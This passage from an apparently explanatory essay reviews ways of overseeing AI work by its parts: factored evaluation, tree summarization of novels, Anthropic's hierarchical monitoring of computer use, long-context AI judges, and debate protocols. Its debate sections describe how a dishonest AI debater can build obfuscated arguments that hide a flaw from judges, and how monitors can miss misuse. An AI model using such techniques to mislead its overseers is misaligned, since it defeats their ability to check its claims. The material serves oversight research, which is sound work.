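| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The first row shows the main result. The procedure accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, and rejected 24 of the 25 false claims. It also rejected 14 true claims. The 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate, so with about 32 judgments per tree, a claim could fail because one person found one step very unlikely. When Ought used the middle estimate instead, the procedure was barely more accurate than rejecting every claim, which would have been right 51% of the time.

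Ought picked the settings in the first row after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall with precision above 0.80. The control group shows how much this can inflate precision. Its judges saw only the main claim, with no evidence, and their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike. The same search still gave them a precision of 1.0, using a setting that accepted just two claims, both true. Even if the settings hadn't been fitted to the data, 10 right out of 11 would be compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.98.

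The experiment also doesn't show whether more levels help. In a simpler version, judges saw the main claim and quotations, with no subclaims in between. With settings fitted in the same way, precision was 0.82 and recall was 0.36. Ought doesn't consider the difference from the deeper trees significant, and some judges of the deeper trees had more text to read.

### Why judges accepted false claims

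To study the mistakes, Ought used the setting with the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. It counted nine false claims that judges had accepted there, though the precision in the table implies eight. Judges overlooked the absence of key evidence in eight of the nine cases, and individual steps were too complex in eight. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three. Three of the nine claims may not have been false, and in two cases the second expert had chosen poor quotations.

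One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The evidence was two quotations in which Ebert calls the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Someone who sees only these words may well picture teenagers. The review makes it clear that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate. Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full review, then

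P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

This is the same failure as with Elizabeth's hand, but here it happened to human judges who had real evidence. The second expert struggled to correct it because the clues to the characters' ages were scattered through a review of up to 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters.

The absent evidence is more worrying because the judges had enough information to notice it. In one case, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements, that it criticized Chinese Communism, that its reception was political, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them identified what the reviewer was excited about, which was the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap,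 and the second expert had no way to point it out, since quoting a review can't show that an argument is missing something.

At the same setting, the procedure rejected 12 true claims. For half of them, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review describes a woman who puts up with a racist at work, a truck belching smoke at her in traffic, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole shows that the critic likes the film, but no single sentence or handful of short quotations does. A theme spread thinly through a novel gets lost in a summarization tree for much the same reason.

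These results don't transfer directly to summaries. A leaf labeler reads a whole passage, while Ought's judges read excerpts that someone had picked to persuade them, so misleading quotation should be less common in a summarization tree. But the experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, and they had chosen claims that suited short arguments. The results might have been worse with harder claims. The experiment also tests only accuracy, because nobody had to judge whether the arguments covered what mattered most in the review.

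The complexity of the steps is a problem because splitting up a task helps only if the pieces are easier to judge correctly than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it an open question how far this holds for AI safety research, where experts may disagree about the pieces too. Ought planned larger trees and better rebuttals. But the alignment writer Wei Dai later commented on the post announcing Ought's results, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), that the results did not seem very conclusive. Dai also asked whether there had been any further experiments, and no one replied there.

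### What newer studies add

The closest recent study is *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), from Microsoft Research. The researchers rebuilt tree summaries for 22 of the books that Kim and colleagues had used and kept every intermediate summary, which they had not found in any earlier dataset. The books averaged 118,000 tokens. They split the final summaries into 734 claims, each with a label, based on human judgment, for whether the book supports it. About half of the labels came from the earlier work, and the researchers made the rest by hand.

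VeriTrail traces a claim from the root summary back toward the book. A language model looks for support in the root's inputs, then in the inputs of the nodes where it found support, and so on. If a child summary supports the claim but the text beneath it doesn't, the error probably entered in the child summary. For *In an Instant*, this search could show which summary first included the claim that Mo died.

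That provides half of the missing evidence. But the human labels cover only claims in the final summaries, so they don't show whether a person would have approved each intermediate summary when judging it against its inputs. The method also can't find what the final summary left out, because it starts from the claims in that summary.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026) scores two levels separately, though for a different task. AI agents organized scattered material, such as sections of meeting summaries, into hierarchies, and the benchmark compared the results with a reference. In all three families of tasks, relations between the larger groups were wrong more often than relations between the small items. In two of them, 97% of outputs had errors at both levels. Upper levels may be harder, or errors at lower levels may cause errors above them. Scoring each level against the reference can't distinguish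 between these explanations, for the same reason a reader's rating of a root summary can't.

There is also evidence that errors need not build up much with stronger models. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) had models pass a message along a chain and tested how much of its content survived six handovers. With a strong model, most message formats showed almost no decline along the chain, and content was lost mainly when the model first put it into a message. Even free prose lost only 0.4 percentage points between the first handover and the sixth. But these models had to restate everything faithfully, whereas a node in a summarization tree has to discard most of its input. The study suggests that the collapses other researchers have seen come from steps that transform the content, or from weak models. The result makes it less likely that current models garble names and events at every level,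 but it is little evidence of whether they keep the right ones.

### The experiment still to be done

The missing experiment would collect ratings of each node and of the final book summary for the same trees, then trace each failure to its source. The trees should summarize books that weren't in the model's training data, and a program should save every node's inputs and output.

The comparison depends on getting three ratings of the same summary. For a node at height 1, one judge rates the summary against the child summaries, as in local judging. A second rates it against the passage of the book beneath the node, and a third rates it after reading the whole book. If the ratings are 6, 5 and 3, the drop from 6 to 5 comes from errors or omissions in the leaf summaries, and the drop from 5 to 3 comes from problems that a judge can't see without the rest of the book. The first two ratings should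 be equal at a leaf, and the last two should be equal at the root.

Comparing step ratings with whole-text ratings works only if a 5 means the same to each judge. To check this, the researchers could mix in summaries that careful readers of the book wrote for the same nodes. If these also lose points as judges see more text, the standard has become stricter, and the researchers can subtract that loss from the loss for the model's summaries. Judges should also mark individual false claims and omissions, because an overall rating can hide a single bad sentence.

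The next step would be to trace each failure that readers report in the root summary.

| What readers report | What the saved tree shows | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim | At some node, the input doesn't support it | The model made an error and the local judge missed it |
| A false claim | Every input supports it, including the passage at the leaf | The passage misleads without the rest of the book |
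| A false impression from true claims | Each claim has support, but the summaries lost a date, a name or a reason | The local judge could not see what the wording would suggest higher up |
| A missing event or theme | A node dropped it and kept something less important in its own input | The model chose badly and the local judge missed it |
| A missing event or theme | Every node that dropped it made the best choice for its input | Its importance shows only across the book |

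Better labelers could fix the failures in the first and fourth rows. The other failures would remain even with perfect labelers, so their share of the total matters most in deciding whether good nodes imply a good whole.

Tracing shows where an error entered but not how much it lowered the rating of the whole summary. To measure this, the researchers could correct the faulty leaf summaries, have the model rewrite everything above them, and ask readers to rate the new root summary. If the rating rises nearly to the level of the node ratings, errors from below explain most of the gap. They would also need to rerun some trees without corrections, since the OpenAI summaries changed noticeably when the program only cut the book in different places.

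Another control varied the number of questions each judge had to answer. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had AI judges grade an attempt to replicate a research paper against 116 criteria. They measured agreement with expert grades by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. One judge that graded all 116 criteria at once reached 0.60, and giving it a far larger computing budget didn't help. Several copies of the same judge, which each saw the entire submission but graded only a share of the criteria, reached 0.79.

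Dividing the questions among judges can help even when each judge still reads the whole text. A summarization tree divides both the questions and the text, so comparing local judges with one overloaded reader would mix up the benefit of shorter checklists with the harm of missing context. The experiment should therefore include readers of the whole book who each answer only a few questions. Dividing the questions doesn't always help, since Akinwande and colleagues saw no decline when a single judge checked many easy facts, but judging a novel's main themes is harder than checking easy facts.

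The rest of the design could follow Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They kept the AI judge and its instructions the same and changed only what it could see. On one collection of claims, adding the source text raised balanced accuracy from 0.57–0.59 to 0.78–0.80 for three judges of very different prices. They also recorded 83 testable predictions in advance and reported that only 32 of the 81 they tested passed. Ought's settings would be easier to trust if they had been chosen in the same way.

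They found that when the judge of a news summary saw a correct reference summary next to the article, it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article. It presumably objected to good summaries that differed from the reference. People may react in a similar way, which would be a problem for the OpenAI procedure because its readers wrote their own summaries before rating the model's. Some readers in the new experiment should rate first and write afterwards.

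AI judges could do some of the rating, but people would have to check them first. Ou and Lapata tested a version of the summarization tree that passes excerpts from the book up the tree instead of summaries. It scored higher on average than the ordinary tree on two automatic measures of accuracy. But when they checked the claims for one novel by hand, 48.8% were correct, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary tree.

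They limited that check to one book because of the expense. They cited the study by Kim and colleagues, in which about ten hours of work per book cost $200 to $250 with readers who already knew the books. The full experiment would cost more, though not prohibitively. On OpenAI's timings, a local judge needs about 17 hours for every node of an average tree, and a judge who reads the stretch of text beneath each upper node needs about 26. With two judges of each kind and two people who have already read the book, the total is roughly 105 hours per book. Twenty-two books would take about 2,300 hours and cost around $50,000 at the rates in Kim's study. Even at their fastest pace, OpenAI's labelers must have spent at least 3,000 hours on the project's 100,000 training labels.

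## Checking nodes against the original text

Many of the failures described so far occur because labelers are allowed to judge a summary only against its direct input. The obvious fix is to let them consult the book. Wu and colleagues outline such a design in an appendix to their paper, and they found it more appealing than the one they built.

### The lower summaries as a guide

In the appendix's design, the labeler at each node judges how well the output summarizes the part of the book beneath that node, which is 10 to 13 chunks at height 1 and the whole book at the root. The labeler still receives the child summaries, but uses them as a guide to the text and can look up the original when they are confusing or contradict each other. The model that writes the summary could do the same. Wu and colleagues call the model that supplies the lower summaries a "helper model", and thought the design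 would be especially attractive if the helper could also answer questions.

Under local judging, a labeler who approves the root summary affirms only that it is a good summary of a few shorter summaries. Concluding that it is a good summary of the book takes the whole proof, with its five premises. In the helper-model design, the labeler affirms that conclusion directly. Approvals lower down only indicate how far the labeler can rely on the child summaries, so no property has to carry over from one level to the next. In training, the reward at the root would be what Wu and colleagues call the "true" reward, since it would measure the finished summary and not just the last step.

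But the labeler still hasn't read the book, so the verdict is only as good as their choice of where to look.

In the stolen necklace example, a labeler at height 1 who looks up the scene can reject "Robert steals the necklace" and can approve a summary that corrects the mistake, even though local judging would penalize the correction. Checking the original text can also catch errors caused by missing context, but only higher in the tree. A leaf covers only its own chunk, so its labeler will still approve a summary that takes Wickham's story about Darcy at face value. Darcy's letter, which contradicts the story, comes nineteen chapters later. The first labeler responsible for both chapters is at height 2 or at the root, and would have to suspect a problem before looking for one.

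Wu and colleagues kept the simpler rule because of practical obstacles, but the design can also take a lot of labelers' time. A labeler who reads everything the root node covers spends twelve hours on it, and the tree exists to avoid that much reading. The design saves time only if labelers can reach a sound verdict after reading a small part of the book.

### Following a claim down to its passage

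A checker can limit the reading by tracing a claim from the root summary down through the tree to a passage of the book, as *VeriTrail* does automatically. At the maximum lengths in the OpenAI project, the inputs along one such path total about 5,000 tokens, or 20 minutes of reading at the labelers' pace for leaf passages. Further claims take less time because the paths overlap near the top.

Tracing exposes the false claim about Robert and anything else the model invented or garbled on the way up the tree. It can also distinguish two people who share a name. A labeler who traces both halves of the story about "Miss Bennet" finds two different scenes, and by reading them closely can work out that one is about Jane and the other about Elizabeth.

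Wu and colleagues recommend tracing for a "relatively isolated fact". Support for a claim such as "she slowly comes to resent him" is spread over the whole novel, so tracing it doesn't lead to a single passage. Automatic checkers have trouble with such claims. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) examined six checkers and found them less reliable when a claim contained a lot of information and overlapped in meaning with large parts of the source. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tests something close to tracing an interpretation. A model receives an entire novel and a piece of literary criticism with a quotation missing, and has to supply the quotation. Even the better models struggled with subtle literary cues.

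A passage can also mislead when read on its own. If the root summary has Elizabeth accepting a proposal at a ball, the path ends at Darcy's "application for her hand", which seems to confirm the claim. The labeler has to read on, and the tree doesn't show how far or where. Searching the book may not help much. In a study by Saifullah and colleagues, a model answered only 17.6% of questions that span chapters when it worked from passages retrieved by an ordinary search, compared with 89.8% when it used a purpose-built store of story facts.

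Tracing also can't reveal what the summary omits, because every trace starts from something the summary includes. If the root summary left out that the book is about a failing marriage, a labeler could trace and confirm every sentence of it without finding that out.

### Starting from the book instead

Omissions are too common to leave unchecked. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. To find an omission, a judge has to start from the source and check what is missing from the summary.

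Karkehabadi and colleagues do this for one fact at a time. They replace the fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measure how much the summary's probability falls under a language model. The probability should drop sharply if the summary expresses the fact and change less if it omits it. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, the method ordered the pair correctly 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. In the murder mystery, an overseer could rewrite the repairman's remark so that the hall clock keeps good time, and check whether the root summary becomes less likely. But the overseer would first have to know to ask about the clock, and working that out is most of the problem.

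Two other methods produce the list of facts automatically. Fox and colleagues tested a more cautious version of the checklist method, which flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete ones. Each flag identifies the missing fact. Lin and Welch trained a detector on clinicians' past summaries, and two doctors reviewed its suggestions for 25 hospital admissions. The doctors confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a set of language-model judges. A similar detector for novels could learn from published plot summaries. It would probably flag a missing wedding or death, since plot summaries usually mention these, but not a missing detail such as a slow clock.

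A labeler can also skip levels and compare the root summary directly with the leaf summaries. The 200 leaf summaries of an average book come to at most about 19,000 words, which takes under two hours to read. This comparison would reveal any major event that the upper nodes dropped, but not a theme already missing from the leaves.

To estimate how often something appears in a book, the labeler can read random passages. Suppose 20 of a novel's 200 passages contain some sign of the heroine's resentment. Reading 30 random passages takes 75 minutes. On average, three of them will contain a sign, and at least three will about 61% of the time. A labeler who finds three can estimate that a tenth of the book's passages contain one. The estimate is rough, but it gives the labeler information about the whole book, which someone judging a single chapter doesn't have. The labeler still has to recognize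 that a detail such as a cold glance is significant.

A labeler who reads passages at random will probably miss a detail that appears only once. Reading 30 of 200 passages gives the labeler a 15% chance of seeing the repairman's remark, and even then the labeler would probably take it for small talk, as the labeler at the leaf did.

### Putting source passages back into the tree

Labelers who look things up catch errors after the model has made them. Ou and Lapata tried to prevent the errors by giving the model excerpts from the source whenever it merges summaries. They selected excerpts in three ways:

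- *Extract*: a program trained to pick out important sentences chooses them from each chunk.
- *Retrieve*: a search program uses the summary of a chunk as its query and returns the passages that match best.
- *Cite*: the model cites passages as it writes, and the program keeps those it cites most often.

In each case, the model received the excerpts either alongside the child summaries ("Support") or in place of them ("Replace"), making six variants. Ou and Lapata tested them on 194 books published after 2022, averaging 133,000 tokens, and on 151 sets of US court documents, averaging 156,000.

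The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B. PRISMA compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert's summary, and penalizes both unsupported facts and missing ones. AlignScore compares the summary with the source text. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

| Method | PRISMA, books | PRISMA, court documents | AlignScore, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, no tree | 35.2 | 41.5 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary tree | 42.2 | 48.2 | 57.8 |
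| Extract-Support | 45.6 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Retrieve-Support | 44.3 | 49.8 | 59.3 |
| Cite-Support | 40.8 | 46.8 | 57.0 |
| Extract-Replace | 23.5 | 42.7 | 59.7 |
| Retrieve-Replace | 25.4 | 43.8 | 66.7 |
| Cite-Replace | 21.8 | 40.6 | 78.4 |

Adding excerpts helped a little when an extraction or search program chose them, but the Cite version did worse than the ordinary tree on both collections. Ou and Lapata report that it was difficult to get the model to cite accurately, so a labeler who uses a model's citations to shorten a trace should treat them as a place to start looking.

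Replacing the summaries was much worse, especially for books. Yet the Replace variants have the highest AlignScores in the table, so an overseer who measured only support in the source would have picked the version that matched the experts' summaries least. Ou and Lapata read these summaries and found that many dwelt on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. An excerpt may take a hundred words to describe an event that a summary covers in ten, which leaves less room for other events. Giving the smaller 8B model room for four times as much excerpted text raised its Retrieve-Replace score on books from 23.3 to 27.9, still well below the 38.4 it reached with Retrieve-Support.

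In the hand check of one novel, 72.7% of the claims in the Extract-Support summary were correct, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary tree. The gain is large but comes from a single book, and more than a quarter of the Extract-Support claims were still wrong or absent from the source.

Excerpts help with errors that a model introduces while merging. If the summary that blames Robert comes with the excerpt "Edmund slipped the necklace into his coat", the model at the next node can correct it. A labeler who saw the same excerpts could approve the correction but would have to read roughly twice as much, since Ou and Lapata kept the excerpts about as long as the summaries. They didn't test the excerpts with judges.

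The method does less for coverage, because each level can draw excerpts only from those selected at the level below. Like the model, the extraction program has to judge from one chunk whether the repairman's remark is important. If it leaves the remark out, no higher node can recover it.

### Anthropic's summaries of computer use

The AI company Anthropic has used a two-level tree to monitor customer activity that nobody could read in full. In October 2024 it released a version of its model Claude that can operate a computer, and needed to find customers who were misusing it. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the system. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. It then reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually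 all from one user, and summarizes how that user works with the tool.

The upper level exists to find patterns that no single interaction shows. Someone who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and only a view across many interactions can distinguish the two. The model also looks for harms that its instructions don't list, which is how it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

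Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred, including summaries with minor deficiencies. These checks compare leaves with their source, so they correspond to local judging at height 0.

Sumers and colleagues found the usage summaries harder to measure because they contain more abstract inferences. In each usage summary, the model cites some interactions as representative. A reviewer reads the summary and, if it seems to indicate misuse, reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model picked the cited interactions to illustrate its own conclusion, so they may not be typical. Sumers and colleagues describe the usage summaries as highly reliable, but give no figures for them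 comparable to the 96% and 98%.

The procedure catches false positives much better than false negatives, because a reviewer has no reason to open an abusive user's interactions if the usage summary makes that user look harmless. Anthropic also runs conventional classifiers that score each interaction separately. These may catch some of the missed users, but not those whose interactions all look harmless on their own. Reading random interactions from unflagged users would help, but Sumers and colleagues consider human review of unflagged traffic impractical at this scale and a possible threat to privacy.

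Monitoring is in some ways easier than summarizing a novel, where the plot can depend on one scene. If 12 of a user's 300 interaction summaries (4%) are inaccurate, a click farm would still be obvious from the other 288. But the pattern could be missed if the model left out the same detail every time. A rater who sees one interaction may reasonably call "clicks a button on a web page" complete, even if it omits the page address that connects the interaction to 299 others. Anthropic reduces this risk by requiring each summary to cover set topics, including the user's intent and any real-world effects. Like giving every chapter node a question about the marriage, this depends on someone choosing the right topics.

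### A model that reads the whole book

A current model can read an entire novel at once, so an overseer could give it the book and the root summary and ask it to judge the summary. This would check the summary against the whole book without a person spending twelve hours reading it. In principle, the model could catch every kind of failure covered so far, including those that no node's judge could see. How well this works in practice depends on how well models judge after reading such a long text in one pass.

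In 2025, models were bad at checking claims against a long text. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether sentences from summaries were true to a novel, and compared its answers with experts' labels. Given the full text, it scored 52.9%, close to chance. Given only the 4,000-token chunk the question came from, it scored 91.6%, and the cost of the evaluation fell from $10.50 to $0.53. So the model could check a claim once someone had found the relevant passage, and tracing finds that passage. *LongRM* (2025) tested models that score answers for use in training. By 4,000 tokens of context, all of them picked the better of two answers less than 50% of the time.

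Newer models are much steadier as inputs grow. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 chose the better of two responses about 81% of the time, and its accuracy stayed about the same from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. A version of Claude Opus averaged about 72% on the same items. Only 17 of the 243 items were at the longest length, and 64,000 tokens is about half of an ordinary novel. The items also covered seven kinds of task, so the 81% isn't specific to judging summaries. A judge that is wrong nearly one time in five is far too unreliable for its approval to guarantee anything, but it may be good enough to choose which summaries a person should examine.

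For full-length novels, the best evidence comes from tests of question answering. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions about 103 novels for *SagaScale* and removed any that strong models could answer without the book. When a novel fit into a model's context, models scored 4.4 points higher on average by reading all of it than by searching it repeatedly. Most of the twelve models still struggled with such long texts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. All twelve are now at least a generation old.

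A judge of summaries also needs to weigh the book as a whole, which question answering doesn't always test. *PRELUDE* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It gives a model an invented backstory for a character and asks whether it fits the novel. In one backstory, Faria, the old prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, joins the Jesuits and goes to Goa. The benchmark labels this a conflict with the plot or the character's motives as a whole, so there may be no single sentence that contradicts it. The best system trailed human readers by more than 15%. Models also often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and when their reasoning had to be right too, the gap exceeded 30%. An overseer should therefore ask a model for its reasons and the passages behind them, and check some of those.

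Having the full source also doesn't make a judge good at noticing what is missing. The judges that Fox and colleagues tested had the entire consultation and still did little better than chance on omissions. Those judges didn't use extended reasoning, so current models that do may perform better. But Fu and colleagues found that models had more difficulty noticing missing lines when fewer were missing, and a fairly good summary of a novel may lack only one important thing.

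An overseer can measure all this before relying on a judge. *CLIPPER* (2025) pairs each true claim about a book with a subtly different false one and gives credit only if the model labels both correctly, so random guessing would earn credit a quarter of the time. To test for omissions, the overseer could take summaries that careful readers consider complete, remove one important element from each, and count how often the judge picks the intact version. People would have to read the books used in the test, but not the ones the judge later evaluates. At the OpenAI labelers' pace, one reader would need about 240 hours to read twenty novels.

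## What the problem means for overseeing arguments and other divided work

Much of the work people want AI systems to do ends in a claim supported by an argument, for example that a proof is correct or that an experiment supports a theory. An argument can also form a tree, with the conclusion at the root and the subclaims that should establish it below. Each subclaim may have its own subclaims, down to leaves that a person can check directly, such as a quotation or a line of algebra.

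### Two kinds of tree

Each step in an argument tree is a claim that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them is true. If every step is valid and every leaf is true, the root must be true, by the same induction that carries accuracy up a summarization tree. An argument can also leave almost everything out. For example, 7 × 13 = 91 is enough to prove that 91 isn't prime. If an argument omits something it needs, the conclusion no longer follows from the subclaims. The judge of that step can see both, and so has the information to notice the gap, though Ought's judges often overlooked such gaps.

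A summarizing node is instead supposed to output what matters most. The judge can check this against the node's input but can't check what lower nodes left out. In the murder mystery, an argument that Dr. Marsh is innocent would rest on the leaf "Marsh left the house at 9". That leaf is false because the clock was slow, and somebody is responsible for checking it. In the summarization tree, the leaf summary that reports the family quarrel and leaves out the clock is accurate, and the tree contains no statement that nothing else in the passage was important.

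An overseer could require the root to include the further claim that "nothing missing from this summary belongs in it", supported by one subclaim for each chapter. Each judge would then have to confirm that nothing from their chapter was wrongly left out, which may make them look harder. But in the ten-chapter novel about resentment, the claim is false even though every subclaim is true, since no chapter contains anything that deserves a place by itself. A careful judge at the root could see that the subclaims don't prove the claim, because ten minor things may add up to a major one, but the argument would not supply the missing theme.

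Checking a mathematical proof or confirming that a program has a particular security flaw is like checking an argument tree. A literature review or a report on how a new AI model behaved in testing is more like a summary, because readers rely on it to mention whatever is important. Many tasks involve both. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, describes a plan for combining studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. An AI system searches for studies, drops those with clear flaws, keeps randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyzes the results together. A judge can tell whether a study meets the criteria by looking at that study alone, but every study in the analysis can pass even if the search missed five unfavorable trials.

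### True answers that mislead

Debate is the best-studied way of overseeing arguments by their parts. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on trials in which people played both the debaters and the judges, and the debaters argued about physics problems. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the problems would be ones they couldn't solve alone. In the structured version, the debaters broke their answers into subquestions, the debate moved to one disputed subquestion at a time, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

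A dishonest debater could exploit this format by giving answers that were all correct but together suggested something false. The honest debater had to dispute one of them, and none was wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to every round the question of which overall answer was better, given that round's questions and answers. The honest debater could choose to debate that question and explain why the true answers didn't support the conclusion.

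In the Pemberley example, an honest debater would concede that every event in the summary happened, dispute that together they show Elizabeth marries for the house, and bring up the facts the summary omits. This remedy works in debate because the debaters know more than the judge. But a labeler at an upper node may not have the omitted facts.

Another rule deals with ambiguous wording. When an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy has no access to anything said since it was saved. If the opponent asked which Miss Bennet accepted Mr. Bingley, the copy would have to name one sister without seeing the later arguments that made one answer more convenient.

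### Flaws that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano found no fix for what they named the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can build a large argument with a few flaws, so that both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither knows where the flaws are. Their example is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, has prime factors smaller than itself. The number is the product of two primes that nobody has published.

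1. The honest debater says yes. A primality test can show that a number has such factors without finding them, and this one does. The debater argues that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma guarantees the test's result.
2. The dishonest debater says no. They pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. They choose X so that neither claim looks more doubtful than the other.
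3. The honest debater knows that at least one of the two claims is false, but not which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to halve the range again and again, and after about a thousand halvings would have a factor. RSA encryption depends on this being infeasible.
4. The debate moves to one of the claims. The dishonest debater splits that range in the same way, and the process repeats until the range is small enough for the judge to check. The judge almost certainly finds no factor there.
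5. The dishonest debater makes the same complaint about the honest argument. Some step in the proof of the test must be wrong, they say, though they can't tell which.

The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. To tell them apart, the judge would have to check so many steps that debate would save no work.

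Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that mistakes in a proof about primality tests are much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is correct. But as far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and it would look like an honest one. Honest arguments were also long and delicate. Two that they drew up had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree filled in, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater.

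Their appendix shows how to hide a flaw using formal logic. Someone defending a false claim F can pick a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and assert both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and if A is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. They can then defend "A" by picking another such statement B and asserting "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A", and defend "A implies F" the same way. Each round doubles the number of assertions, and exactly one of them is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and a judge who checks 30 at random has about a 3% chance of checking the false one.

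The problem also affects iterated amplification, the 2018 proposal behind OpenAI's book project. In that method, a split is bad if it includes questions the model can't answer, and an overseer can't always tell a tree with a bad split from a good tree without going through the whole tree. OpenAI's fixed rule for cutting up books gave some protection, because every leaf was a short passage that anyone could read. A learned decomposition would lose part of this protection, because the model would choose the questions.

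Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore be either small or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

### Prover-estimator debate

A newer form of debate relies on robust arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, present the July 2026 revision of a design that first appeared in June 2025. It gives the two AI debaters different jobs:

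1. The *prover* splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* assigns each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim, until a human judge can decide the matter directly.

In each round, the estimator's new probabilities should be consistent with the one it gave for the claim above them. If they aren't, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the error and loses if it predicted the wrong direction. In the last round, the human verdict replaces the new probabilities. The stakes rise each round, so a prover that catches an error in a late round makes up for all its earlier losses.

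In ordinary recursive debate, the honest side has to find the flaw, whereas the estimator only has to express reasonable uncertainty about where it might be. Suppose a dishonest prover splits the possible values of RSA-2048's smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains it. If neither debater knows where the factor is, the estimator can give each of the ten subclaims a probability of 90%. The prover must then find a mistaken estimate, but the range it picks probably doesn't contain the factor, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. After another such round, the estimate is off by about 0.01. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains very little by hiding the flaw.

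Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can split the claim into subclaims it knows how to answer and the split is *stable*. *Soundness* means that an honest estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can win on average, even if the prover obfuscates and the split is unstable. The average is over many questions, so the judge can still reach the wrong answer on a particular one. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a step, so each step must have only a few.

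A true claim that depends on 100 true subclaims shows why completeness needs stability. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It then gives each subclaim a probability of 99%, which is only one point too low, but gives the main claim a probability of zero. The prover earns only a tiny reward for pointing out a one-point error. An honest estimator would give the same numbers for an obfuscated argument with 100 steps and one hidden flaw. The protocol can't distinguish the two arguments, so it rejects both, which is safe but loses some correct answers.

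An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims cause only small errors about its conclusion. If each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a modest number. In the example with 100 subclaims, ρ is 100.

The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Its definition limited changes in *conditional* probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected definition limits changes in *marginal* probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true overall. The difference matters when errors occur together, a case the old definition didn't cover. An estimator's probabilities might imply that the subclaims are likely all true, but that if one is false, many others are too. Each subclaim's overall probability then changes very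 little, although the conclusion may change a lot.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate stability with two examples. Suppose an AI system claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and it puts the share at two-thirds. If there is no majority, the system has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it listed as supportive. An opponent who checks one listed paper at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of catching a false statement. If the system instead claims that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so the opponent would have to check all 50.

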